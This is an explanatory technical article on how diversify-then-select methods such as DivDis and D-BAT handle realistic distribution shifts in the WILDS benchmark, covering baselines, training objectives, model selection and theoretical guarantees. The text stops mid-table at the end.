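# How diversify-then-select methods perform on realistic distribution shifts such as WILDS

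## Distribution shift, the WILDS benchmark and the usual baselines

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data on which it is later used. For example, a tumour detector may be trained on slides from three hospitals and then used in a fourth, where technicians stain the tissue differently. Such differences often reduce accuracy. Diversify-then-select methods, one of many proposed remedies, train several models that make the same predictions on the labelled data but different predictions elsewhere, then use a little extra information to choose among them. These methods do well on test problems built around one misleading feature. Their benefit with new hospitals, cameras or users is less clear, and depends a good deal on the benchmark and on what counts as ordinary training.

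### Kinds of shift and kinds of training

A classifier that tells cows from camels is trained on labelled photographs, its source data, and then used on other photographs, its target data. If 950 of 1,000 source photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand, and the other 50 show the reverse, the background alone predicts the right animal in 95% of them. The background is no longer reliable if the target photographs come from a country where cattle graze along the beach. A feature that predicts the label in the source data but not in the target data is called a spurious feature.

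The photographs fall into four groups, one for each animal on each ground. If the target data contain the same four groups in different proportions, the change is a subpopulation shift. If they come from places, devices or users absent from the source, such as a snowbound zoo with its own cameras, it is a domain shift. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, describe both with one formula. Each domain $d$ (a hospital, a user, a demographic group) has a fixed distribution $P_d$, and the data as a whole are a mixture:

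$$P = \sum_d q_d P_d$$

The domain weights $q_d$ differ between source and target. In a subpopulation shift, every target domain has some weight in the source. In a domain shift, also called "domain generalization", no target domain has any weight in the source. Real problems often combine the two.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average loss $\ell$ over the $n$ source examples:

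$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

A classifier that went by the background alone would have an average accuracy of 95% on the source photographs. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, would be zero, since it would get every cow on sand wrong. Group-robust training aims at that second number. Group DRO (for distributionally robust optimization) replaces the average over all examples with the largest of the average losses $L_g$ within each group:

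$$\min_f \; \max_g \; L_g(f)$$

The few cows on sand now carry as much weight as the many on grass. But group DRO requires the source data to include such photographs and to record which group each one belongs to. If every source cow stood on grass and every camel on sand (a complete correlation), there would be no minority group to protect, and a rule about backgrounds would fit the labels as well as a rule about animals. Diversification is meant for this case because it produces both rules and leaves the choice between them for later. Group DRO has a different problem under domain shift. It improves performance on the worst source domain, but a new hospital may not resemble any of the source domains.

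### Five WILDS datasets

Most earlier tests of robustness used artificial shifts, such as recoloured digits or a move from cartoons to photographs. WILDS is a collection of ten datasets from real applications. Koh and colleagues included a dataset only if it met three conditions: ERM's performance had to drop substantially on the target data, the split and the score had to match a realistic use, and the training data had to span several annotated domains so that a method had something to learn from. They also examined other real shifts, including changes of weather and location in driving images, but left them out because performance fell little or not at all. Because WILDS contains only shifts already known to hurt ERM, it cannot be used to estimate how often real shifts do so.

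Each dataset has its own headline score. Five of the ten matter here.

Camelyon17 consists of 96-by-96-pixel patches of lymph-node tissue, and the task is to predict whether the central part of a patch contains tumour. The patches come from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. According to *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding* (2025), three hospitals supply 302,436 training patches, and another 33,560 patches from the same hospitals are used for validation. A fourth hospital supplies 34,904 validation patches, and a fifth, with distinctive staining, supplies the 85,054 test patches. The test score is average accuracy at this single hospital, and Koh and colleagues warn developers against overfitting to it.

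In CivilComments, a model must classify comments on online articles as toxic or not under subpopulation shift. The annotations record whether a comment mentions any of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White), and a model may treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. Pairing each identity with each label gives 16 groups, and the score is the lowest accuracy among them. The groups overlap, as *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes, so a comment about Black women counts in two.

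In the Amazon dataset, the input is the text of a product review and the label is its rating, from one to five stars. Training and test reviews come from different users. The score is the tenth percentile of accuracy across users, so a model that scores 54% is at least 54% accurate for about nine users in ten. Improving average accuracy does not raise this score if accuracy for the worst-served users stays the same.

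FMoW (Functional Map of the World) contains satellite images in 62 categories of building or land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, which creates a domain shift over time. Models are scored by their accuracy in the worst of five world regions. This adds a subpopulation shift, because some regions, such as Africa, have far fewer images than others.

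iWildCam holds photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras, of which 243 serve for training, 32 for validation and 48 for testing. A model must recognise 182 species at cameras it has never seen, with different vegetation, lighting and angles. The score is macro F1. For each species one takes the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the model's identifications are correct) and recall (how many of the animals it finds), and then averages over species with equal weight. A rare cat counts for as much as a common deer.

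### Validation labels and unlabelled data

Methods tested on WILDS differ in what data they have access to, which is easy to miss in a table of results. In four of the five datasets, the official validation set is out of distribution because it comes from another hospital, other cameras, other users, or the years 2013 to 2015. The exception is CivilComments, where the same identities appear in every split. Koh and colleagues used the labeled validation sets to set hyperparameters and decide when to stop training for every method, including ERM. The standard baseline therefore already makes some mild use of labels from outside the source distribution. A diversification method has an advantage over it in label access if it selects its model using labels from the test hospital, for example, but not if it uses the same validation labels.

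Studies disagree on how much the out-of-distribution validation set helps with model selection. Earlier work on DomainBed, a benchmark with fewer and more sharply different domains, found that selecting models on validation data from the source worked better than selecting on data from another domain. Koh and colleagues found the out-of-distribution set as good or better on WILDS. On iWildCam, however, *Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports only a weak correlation between validation and test performance, so model selection there is noisy. Some papers also depart from the official splits. For example, *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) chooses its model on source data alone and then merges the fourth and fifth Camelyon17 hospitals into a single target. This design is sound, but its results are not comparable with scores on the fifth hospital alone.

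A year after the benchmark came out, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets. This release is called WILDS 2.0. The labelled data and scoring stayed the same, so the WILDS home page describes all earlier results as directly comparable. The new examples come from the source, validation or target domains, or from extra domains that have no labels.

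| Dataset | Labelled examples | Unlabelled: source | Unlabelled: validation | Unlabelled: target | Unlabelled: extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 455,954 | 1,799,247 | 600,030 | 600,030 | none |
| FMoW | 141,696 | 11,948 | 155,313 | 173,208 | none |
| Amazon | 539,502 | none | 266,066 | 268,761 | 2,927,841 |
| CivilComments | 448,000 | none | none | none | 1,551,515 |
| iWildCam | 203,029 | none | none | none | 819,120 |

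The gaps in the target column matter most for diversification, because some diversification methods look for models that disagree on unlabelled target inputs. The official release has no such inputs for iWildCam and CivilComments, so running these methods there means using the extra domains (3,215 other cameras for iWildCam) or the test inputs with their labels hidden.

### How the baselines compared

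Koh and colleagues compared ERM with three methods that use the domain annotations: CORAL, IRM (invariant risk minimization) and Group DRO. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's internal features. IRM penalises features for which the best linear classifier changes from one domain to the next. The table gives each method's scores on the target data, averaged over repeated runs.

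| Dataset | ERM, no shift | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| CivilComments | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Amazon | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| FMoW | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| iWildCam | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |

The meaning of the "no shift" column varies slightly by dataset. For Camelyon17 and iWildCam, it is the score on held-out source data. For FMoW, it is the score of a model that also trained on target data. For the two text datasets, it is the average score over everyone rather than the score for the worst-served.

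Group DRO, CORAL and IRM clearly helped only on CivilComments, the one pure subpopulation shift. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there by 14 points, and the gains of CORAL and IRM came from the way the implementation oversampled the minority groups. On the other datasets the three methods mostly matched ERM or did worse, and IRM scored half as high as ERM on iWildCam. Results on Camelyon17 varied so much between repeated runs of the same method, with standard deviations of roughly six to eight points, that a difference of a few points means very little. WILDS's *get started* page therefore advises against developing a method on that dataset alone.

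These results are from 2020 and 2021, and later work improved on the ERM figures in particular. A year later, Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM on Camelyon17 with random changes to the images, including colour shifts that imitate differences in staining. Accuracy on the test hospital rose from 70.8% to 82.0%, a larger gain than any of the three specialised methods had produced there. On CivilComments, ERM with balanced classes reached 66.6%, closing most of the gap to Group DRO. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* likewise found that small changes to the training settings improved the baseline by a relatively large margin, mainly on FMoW. A new method reported to beat ERM on one of these datasets may therefore have been compared with a weak version of it.

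Unlabelled data improved results further, but only on some datasets. On Camelyon17, Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% by pre-training on unlabelled target patches with SwAV, a technique that learns to group images without labels. Noisy Student, in which a trained model labels new images for a successor to learn from, reached 86.7% there and raised FMoW from 34.8% to 37.8%. On iWildCam, where they had no target images to use, nothing they tried improved on ERM. For a diversification method that uses unlabelled target data, the fair baseline is results like these, not ERM trained on the source data alone.

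### The leaderboards and the state of results in 2026

WILDS has two leaderboards. Koh and colleagues reserved the main one for training algorithms that use the default network and no outside data, and the other is for methods that use new architectures or extra pretraining. Much recent work belongs on the second. For example, *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) runs its classifiers on features from Phikon, a network pretrained separately on pathology images, and states that its Camelyon17 results are not meant as a standard submission.

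Baseline performance depends heavily on pretraining. In *Who Needs Labels?* (2026), a supervised model trained from scratch on iWildCam levelled off at a macro F1 of about 10% on new cameras, while its training accuracy rose to 93%. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) tested CLIP, which OpenAI pretrained on images and text from the internet, and found that it does poorly on both iWildCam and FMoW without further training and much better with it.

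The most recent figures for the two datasets are from November 2026. *Proposal2Adapter* (Kamakshidasan, Tang and Tasdizen, 2026) reports that a mid-sized CLIP network fine-tuned with ERM scored 35.2 on iWildCam and 39.4% in the worst FMoW region, against 31.0 and 32.3% in the original table. The paper compares this with methods that adapt the network to each new domain using a handful of unlabelled images. On iWildCam, the paper's own method reached 39.2 with the same network. L2C, an earlier method, only matched ERM at 35.2 but reached 48.6 with a larger version of CLIP, so network size mattered more than the choice of method.

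On FMoW, by contrast, the best of the compared methods, DA-MergeLoRA, reached 52.3% accuracy in the worst region, 13 points above ERM with the same network. Its accuracy over all regions was almost the same as ERM's (57.6% against 57.3%).

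## How diverse models are trained and one is chosen

If animal and background are completely correlated in the source photographs, an animal classifier and a background classifier agree even on photographs held back from training, so those photographs cannot be used to tell the two apart. Researchers call this underspecification, a term from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). According to *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022), that study's main finding was that networks trained from different random seeds had similar accuracy on source data but widely varying accuracy on shifted data.

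### The set of models that fit the source data

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe underspecification through a set of near-optimal models. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the functions a network can represent, and $L_S(f)$ the average loss of $f$ on the source distribution. The ε-optimal set is

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L_S(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

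When ε is small, any two members make almost the same predictions on source data, but they can disagree on other data. Suppose the target data are four photographs: a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand. The source labels determine the predictions for the cow on grass and the camel on sand. Each of the other two could get either label, which leaves four possible sets of predictions. One follows the animal, one follows the background, one labels both ambiguous animals as cows, and one labels both as camels. Lee and colleagues treat functions with the same predictions on the target data as a single function, which reduces an infinite set to a finite one. The finite set can still be enormous, since a thousand ambiguous photographs allow $2^{1000}$ labellings, and a handful of heads can represent only a few of them.

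The choice of ε matters more with real data, where misleading features seldom predict the label perfectly. If the background gives the right label for only 95% of source photographs, the background classifier has a 5% error rate, so it is not in the set when ε allows only 1%. A large network may still memorise the exceptions in its training data and follow the background everywhere else. Lee and colleagues say that their method will not produce diverse heads when only one function can reach a low training loss.

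Ordinary training returns one member of the set, usually one that depends on the simplest predictive feature. Repeating it with new random seeds tends to give the same kind of model. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) showed this with collages of four tiles (a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle), each of which predicts the label by itself. In five runs of 32 models each, every ordinarily trained model used only the digit, and none beat chance on images where a different tile carried the label. Similarly, many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the drain that doctors insert to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain and miss patients who have not yet been treated.

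### DivDis: heads with independent predictions

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one network with a shared body and several heads, two by default. Each training step uses a batch of labelled source inputs and a batch of unlabelled target inputs.

On the source batch, DivDis computes each head's cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the head gives to the correct label. This ordinary training loss keeps every head accurate on the source data.

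On the target batch, DivDis computes the mutual information between each pair of heads, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's:

$$I(f_i, f_j) = \sum_{a,b} p_{ij}(a,b) \, \log \frac{p_{ij}(a,b)}{p_i(a)\, p_j(b)}$$

Here $p_{ij}(a,b)$ is the share of target inputs that head $i$ labels $a$ and head $j$ labels $b$, while $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the label shares of each head. Since heads output probabilities rather than labels, the code multiplies the two heads' probabilities for each input and averages the products over the batch. Mutual information is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. Lee and colleagues prefer independence to disagreement because a head and its exact opposite disagree on every input but rely on the same features.

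Independence alone leaves a loophole. A head that labels every target input "cow" is independent of any other head, since its prediction never varies. DivDis therefore adds a term that compares each head's label shares on the target batch with a set of expected shares $p(a)$, usually those of the source data:

$$R(f_i) = \sum_a p_i(a) \, \log \frac{p_i(a)}{p(a)}$$

The full objective is

$$\min \; \sum_i L_S(f_i) \; + \; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} I(f_i, f_j) \; + \; \lambda_2 \sum_i R(f_i)$$

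The developer chooses the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Lee and colleagues set both to 10 in their simplest tests, and tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 1 to 1,000 on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. The expected label shares did not need to be exact on Waterbirds, where even a share of 0.1 gave a worst-group accuracy close to 80%. The assumption that label shares resemble the source's is harder to defend at a new wildlife camera, where the mix of species may be very different.

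A training step takes about twice as much compute as in ERM, because two batches pass through the network. In a small two-dimensional test, both heads first settled near the ERM solution. They separated only after about 100 steps, when the mutual information began to fall.

*Diversify and Conquer* (2025) also trains several heads on a shared network to differ on unlabelled data, but it keeps all of them and treats inputs on which they disagree as likely outliers.

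### D-BAT: a second model that contradicts the first

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) at the same time as DivDis. It uses separate networks and trains them one after another. The first model, $h_1$, comes from ERM and then stays fixed. The second model, $h_2$, has to fit the same source labels while paying a penalty for agreeing with $h_1$ on a set of unlabelled inputs $D_u$:

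$$\min_{h_2} \; L_S(h_2) \; + \; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_u} \big[ A_x(h_1, h_2) \big]$$

For two classes, 0 and 1, the agreement loss on an input $x$ is

$$A_x(h_1, h_2) = -\log \big( p_1(0)\, p_2(1) + p_1(1)\, p_2(0) \big)$$

where $p_1(0)$ is the probability that $h_1$ gives to class 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the chance that the models would give different labels if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. The loss is zero when they are certain to differ, and it grows without limit as they become certain to agree. With more than two classes, D-BAT takes the class that one of the models predicts and lumps all the others together as its alternative. A third or fourth model pays a penalty for its average agreement with all the earlier ones.

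The reasoning behind D-BAT is a worst-case argument. Suppose that some function labels both the source and the target correctly. It must then belong to $\mathcal{H}_S^*$, the set of models that are optimal on the source, so the target error of $h_1$ cannot exceed its largest disagreement with a member of that set:

$$L_T(h_1, h_{\text{true}}) \; \le \; \max_{h_2 \in \mathcal{H}_S^*} L_T(h_1, h_2)$$

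Here $L_T$ measures how much two functions differ on target inputs. Training $h_2$ to fit the source and otherwise contradict $h_1$ is an attempt to find the member that attains that maximum. However, the agreement loss is a smooth substitute for counting disagreements, and Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that it has no formal guarantee of consistency with that count.

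Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models at once. They found it unstable, and in a two-dimensional test it missed the simplest solution and returned two more complicated ones. Sequential training always keeps the ERM model among the candidates, which is a useful safeguard on real data, where the simplest feature may well be the right one. DivDis with two heads does not guarantee that the ERM solution is kept, but adding more heads takes little extra compute, whereas D-BAT has to train a new network for each additional model.

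The unlabelled inputs for D-BAT need not come from the target. In one test on Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four visual styles, the models were trained on product photographs and clip art, trained to disagree on artworks, and tested on ordinary photographs. The weight α ranged from 0.000001 to 1 across experiments. Pagliardini and colleagues attribute the small values partly to network size, because a large network can more easily disagree on the unlabelled inputs without using any new feature of the source data.

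### The two losses on four target photographs

The four photographs of cows and camels show how differently the two methods define diversity. Suppose ERM has produced the background head. One candidate for the second head recognises the animal, and another always gives the opposite of the background head's answer.

| Target photograph | Background head | Animal head | Opposite of background head |
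|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | camel |
| Cow on sand | camel | cow | cow |
| Camel on grass | cow | camel | camel |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel | cow |

Every head predicts two cows and two camels, so the label-share term in DivDis is zero for all of them if the expected shares are equal. For the background and animal heads, each of the four combinations of labels occurs once. Every joint share is therefore 1/4, which is also the product of the separate shares, 1/2 × 1/2:

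$$I = 4 \times \tfrac14 \log \frac{1/4}{1/4} = 0$$

For the background head and its opposite, only two combinations occur, each in half of the photographs:

$$I = 2 \times \tfrac12 \log \frac{1/2}{1/4} = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

Two heads that always disagree can have the largest mutual information possible with two labels, and so can two identical heads, because one head's answer determines the other's in both cases. Mutual information therefore does not distinguish perfect opposition from perfect agreement. DivDis prefers the animal head.

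D-BAT computes a loss for each photograph separately. If both heads are 90% confident, the loss is $-\log(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9) = 1.71$ when they agree and $-\log(0.9^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.20$ when they disagree. The animal head agrees with the background head on two of the four photographs, so its average loss is 0.96, compared with 0.20 for the opposite head, which never agrees.

| Pair of heads | Photographs with the same label | Mutual information, full confidence | Mutual information, 90% confidence | D-BAT loss, full confidence | D-BAT loss, 90% confidence |
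|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and animal | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.96 |
| Background and its opposite | 0 of 4 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Two identical heads | 4 of 4 | 0.69 | 0.22 | infinite | 1.71 |

The agreement loss thus favours the opposite pair. But the opposite head labels a cow on grass as a camel. At 90% confidence, that mistake raises its source loss from 0.11 to 2.30, while the agreement loss falls by only 0.76, so the opposite head has the lower total loss only if α is above about 2.9. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, likewise found that D-BAT ends up with the opposite classifier in a two-dimensional version of this problem when α is large enough to enforce disagreement.

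A large network can avoid the trade-off if it can distinguish source photographs from target photographs. It can then give the correct answer on the source photographs and the opposite answer on the target photographs, and so satisfy both parts of the objective without learning anything about animals. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when distinguishing the two datasets is easier than learning a new feature. This may often be true of real shifts, since every image from a new hospital or camera shows that hospital's stain or that camera's view.

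The preference reverses if the target contains only the cow on sand and the camel on grass. The animal and background heads then give opposite labels to every photograph, so their mutual information is log 2, the worst possible value, and D-BAT's loss is at its lowest. Benoit and colleagues describe the difference with the spurious ratio, the share of a dataset on which the spurious rule and the true rule give the same label. It is 0.5 for the four photographs and 0 for these two.

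This also explains a dispute between the two original papers. Pagliardini and colleagues called mutual information "theoretically the wrong measure" and showed an experiment in which minimising it produced a wrong, diagonal boundary between the classes. But they drew their unlabelled points only from the disputed regions, where the spurious ratio is 0. In the corresponding test by Lee and colleagues, the points came from all regions, the ratio was 0.5, and DivDis recovered the correct boundary. Neither loss is right in general, and a developer with unlabelled images from a new hospital does not know their spurious ratio.

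### Diversity in the input

DivDis and D-BAT both compare predictions. The method in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* instead compares the parts of the input on which those predictions depend, using the input gradient. This gradient records how much a model's score would change if each element of the input changed slightly. (The "input" may be the image itself or the features that a shared network has extracted from it.) For models $f_1, \dots, f_n$ and training inputs $x_k$, the objective is

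$$\min \; \sum_i L_S(f_i) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{i \ne j} \sum_k \nabla f_i(x_k) \cdot \nabla f_j(x_k)$$

where $\nabla f_i$ is the gradient of the model's highest class score. The dot product is large when both models respond to the same elements. A head that responds only to the animal's pixels and a head that responds only to the background have a dot product of zero. Teney and colleagues connect this to shifted data with a linear approximation: the models have to give the same answers at the training points, but if their gradients differ, their answers drift apart as inputs move away from those points.

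This method needs no unlabelled target data, so it would suit datasets such as iWildCam, for which the official WILDS release has none. Its weakness is that gradients can differ in trivial ways. If two models respond to neighbouring pixels of the same patch of grass, their gradients will be orthogonal even though both models detect grass. The original method used up to 96 models to compensate for this.

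*Predicting is not Understanding* made two changes. It replaced the dot product with the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is zero for orthogonal gradients and one for parallel or opposite ones. A head and its exact opposite therefore get the maximum penalty, as they do in DivDis. It also added an "on-manifold" term that penalises a model for responding to changes that do not occur in natural images, such as a single pixel changing by itself:

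$$\big\| \, \text{proj}(\nabla f(x)) - \nabla f(x) \, \big\|^2$$

The projection keeps only the part of the gradient that corresponds to natural variation. A separate model learns this projection from unlabelled images, ideally including some of the kind expected at test time, so this version is less independent of target data than the original. On the collages, Teney and colleagues averaged the accuracy of the best model for each of the four tiles. Eight models trained with the dot product alone reached 64.2%, and eight trained with the cosine and the on-manifold term reached 76.2%. Training with the dot product alone reached 79.2%, but only with 128 models.

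Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with their own implementation of the 2021 input-gradient method on higher-resolution collages of the same kind. Sixteen models trained with the input-gradient method learned to use the digit but stayed near chance on the other tiles. DivDis with four heads reached 73.0% on house numbers and 69.2% on clothing, but only 52.7% on vehicles. The comparison somewhat favours DivDis because it had unlabelled images in which the four tiles varied independently, which the input-gradient method does not use.

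### Choosing one model

All of these methods produce several models that the developer cannot rank using the source labels. Choosing among them requires more information, and existing selection rules differ in how much they need and when they need it.

By default, DivDis scores each unlabelled target input by the total distance between the heads' predictions, $\sum_{i \ne j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|$, and an expert labels the $m$ inputs with the highest scores. DivDis then keeps the head that is right most often on them. Lee and colleagues usually set $m$ to 16, but one label can be enough if the heads disagree on that input, as they would on a cow on sand but not on a cow on grass. In their experiment on images that join a digit to a vehicle, a single label identified the better head. The rule requires an expert who can label specific inputs after training. It also relies on the most disputed inputs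 being typical of all disputed inputs, which is a safe assumption when the heads follow two clean rules but less safe when they disagree mainly on blurred or unusual images.

Labels for randomly chosen target inputs are easier to arrange, because the expert can provide them before training. But many of them are wasted on inputs where the heads agree. If two heads disagree on 5% of target inputs, 16 random labels have only a 56% chance of including a disputed input. Random labelling worked with 32 labels on the digit-and-vehicle images, where the heads disagreed far more often. The number of labels that Lee and colleagues' bound requires grows with the inverse square of the gap in error between the best two heads.

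Choosing a head with heat maps requires no target labels. Grad-CAM, a standard visualisation technique, highlights the regions of an image that contribute most to a prediction. On one source image, Lee and colleagues found that the two heads predicted the same label, but one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. A person who knows that the vehicle is the relevant feature can choose the second head. Existing outlines of the objects in an image could replace the person. The method works best when the true and spurious features are in different parts of the image. In a tissue slide, cell shape and stain colour occupy the same pixels, so it is hard to tell from a heat map which one a head uses.

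D-BAT selects the model with the higher validation accuracy. The validation set must differ from the source data, on which all the candidates do equally well. For Camelyon17, Pagliardini and colleagues used the labelled images from the fourth hospital, which the WILDS rules also make available to ERM. For Waterbirds and Office-Home, they used validation images from the same distribution as the test images, so the choice depended on target labels. They also used the validation labels to set α.

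Validation data from one new place may not identify the best model for another. Teney and colleagues found that the Camelyon17 models that did best at the fourth hospital were typically not the best at the fifth. A small labelled sample from the fifth hospital solved this problem, since accuracy on 1% of its patches (fewer than 1,000) had a 99.87% correlation with test-set accuracy. Their published scores still rely on oracle selection, which uses the test labels to pick the best model, so the scores are an upper bound on what a user could achieve.

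Choosing the weights of the diversity terms is a separate problem that may need less information. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on the standard version of Waterbirds with 25 combinations of these weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The combination with the highest accuracy on held-out source data had a worst-group accuracy of 84.7% on the target, compared with 85.6% for the best of the 25.

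A selection rule can only choose among the models that training produced. Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background were completely correlated. Their selection step reached 36.0% worst-group accuracy when applied to two independently trained networks, barely above the plain ensemble's 34.8%, and 82.4% when applied to two DivDis heads.

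## What theory guarantees about disagreement and selection

A guarantee for diversify-then-select methods requires proof that training produces at least one head that works on the target, and that a few labels are enough to identify it. Proofs about training exist only for very small problems. Proofs about selection apply more widely, but the number of labels they require depends heavily on how the heads differ.

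### D-BAT in a world with two features

Pagliardini and colleagues proved that D-BAT finds the second feature when there are only two. In terms of cows and camels, let $b$ be 1 for grass and 0 for sand, and let $s$ be 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel. Every source photograph shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand, in equal numbers. The first model goes by the background alone and is certain of its answers. The unlabelled photographs show only cows on sand and camels on grass, again in equal numbers. The second model must label every source photograph correctly and, subject to that, minimise the agreement loss:

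$$\tfrac12 \big[ -\log p_2(\text{cow} \mid b=0, s=1) \; - \; \log p_2(\text{camel} \mid b=1, s=0) \big]$$

The first model labels a cow on sand as a camel and a camel on grass as a cow, so the second model can disagree only by labelling both animals correctly. The loss reaches zero when the second model is certain of both labels. The second model then classifies all four kinds of photograph by the animal and ignores the background.

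This conclusion needs several assumptions:

- There are exactly two features, both binary, and each predicts every source label.
- The first model uses only one of them, with complete confidence.
- The second model can represent any rule over the two features, fits the source labels exactly and reaches the minimum of the agreement loss.
- The unlabelled data break the correlation, and they do so in both directions.

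The last assumption matters most. If the unlabelled photographs showed only cows on grass and camels on sand, the models could disagree only about labels that the source data already determine. If the photographs included cows on sand but no camels on grass, the second model could reach zero agreement loss either by classifying the animal or by labelling everything a cow except a camel on sand.

The number of features matters too. Suppose the weather also predicts every source label, because the cows always stand in rain and the camels in sun. Six of the eight combinations of animal, background and weather are then missing from the source. The animal classifier disagrees with the background classifier on four of the six. A model can do better on the agreement loss by taking the shortcut of reversing every answer on unlabelled inputs. It then disagrees with the background classifier on all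 six, but it labels a cow on grass in the sun as a camel. With two features, the shortcut and the animal classifier are the same function, so the theorem gives no protection against the shortcut in larger problems.

### Diverse models that are all wrong

Benoit and colleagues proved, however, that models can disagree widely without any of them being accurate on the target data. If the source data do not determine the labels of $n$ target inputs, and the network is flexible enough to give those inputs any labels, there can be $2n-1$ models that all fit the source data, with any two agreeing on at most half of the target inputs and none correct on more than half. This limit on agreement covers both methods, because two ideal DivDis heads agree on half of the inputs and two ideal D-BAT models agree on none.

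Two photographs of cows on sand and two of camels on grass are enough to show how this happens. The table lists their correct labels and seven other ways to label them.

| Labelling | Cow 1 | Cow 2 | Camel 1 | Camel 2 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal (the truth) | cow | cow | camel | camel | 4 |
| Background | camel | camel | cow | cow | 0 |
| Always cow | cow | cow | cow | cow | 2 |
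| Always camel | camel | camel | camel | camel | 2 |
| Arbitrary rule A | cow | camel | cow | camel | 2 |
| Opposite of A | camel | cow | camel | cow | 2 |
| Arbitrary rule B | cow | camel | camel | cow | 2 |
| Opposite of B | camel | cow | cow | camel | 2 |

Any two rows agree on two photographs or on none. A developer could therefore train seven models that satisfy the diversity requirement for every pair, with none more accurate than a coin toss. The correct row differs from the others as much as they differ from one another, so diversity alone gives no reason to prefer it.

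For larger $n$, the proof uses the Hadamard code, a set of $2n$ strings of $n$ binary digits in which any two strings differ in at least half of their positions. Flipping the same positions in every string preserves these differences, so some choice of flips turns one string into the correct labelling. The other $2n-1$ strings are the unhelpful models. The code exists when $n$ is a power of two, but not for every $n$. With 1,024 disputed tissue patches, there could be 2,047 unhelpful models. Benoit and colleagues extend the result to problems where the number of classes $q$ is prime and $n$ is a power of $q$, with the models' accuracy no better than $1/q$.

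D-BAT's theorem avoids this problem because it describes a photograph by two binary features. All cows on sand are then the same input and must get the same label, which rules out the four arbitrary rows of the table. A real network receives different pixels for each photograph, so it could label two cows on sand differently. Whether it does depends on its inductive biases, which come from its architecture, pretraining and gradient descent. These biases must favour rules about whole animals or whole backgrounds over arbitrary labellings, and the rule that works on the target must be among the favoured ones.

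The proposition shows only that a bad set of models exists, not that training will find it. To see what training finds, Benoit and colleagues used an agreement score: they trained two networks from different random starts on the same labelling and measured how often the two agreed on new inputs. A high score means that the labelling suits the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some rules rather than others. The models that D-BAT and DivDis found were diverse but also matched this bias, so their labellings were not arbitrary. However, a bias toward simple or familiar rules does not necessarily favour the correct one.

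Diversity can help more when the set of possible models is small. Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads on a two-dimensional problem, and together the heads spanned the whole range of straight boundaries that fitted the source data. Even with linear models, however, the boundary a second model learns depends on the spurious ratio of the unlabelled data.

### How many labels selection takes

Suppose that training has produced a good head. Lee and colleagues bound the number of labels needed to find it in terms of just two quantities, the number of heads and the gap between the best and the second-best. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, gives a bound of this form. If there are $N$ heads, and the best is more accurate than each of the others by at least $\Delta$, then it comes out ahead on $m$ randomly chosen labelled inputs with probability at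 least $1-\delta$ whenever

$$m \; \ge \; \frac{2}{\Delta^2} \, \ln \frac{N-1}{\delta}$$

The bound on the number of labels does not depend on the size of the network or the target dataset. The number of heads has a mild effect. For a 95% chance of success, going from 2 heads to 64 multiplies the number of labels by about 2.4 if the gap stays the same. Halving the gap quadruples the number of labels.

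With two heads and two classes, the exact probability is easy to calculate. On any input where the heads disagree, exactly one of them is right. If an expert labels 15 such inputs at random, and the better head is right on a share $p$ of all disputed inputs, it wins when it is right on at least eight:

$$P(\text{better head wins}) = \sum_{k=8}^{15} \binom{15}{k} p^k (1-p)^{15-k}$$

| Better head right on disputed inputs | Chance of winning with 15 labels | Labels for a 95% chance |
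|---|---|---|
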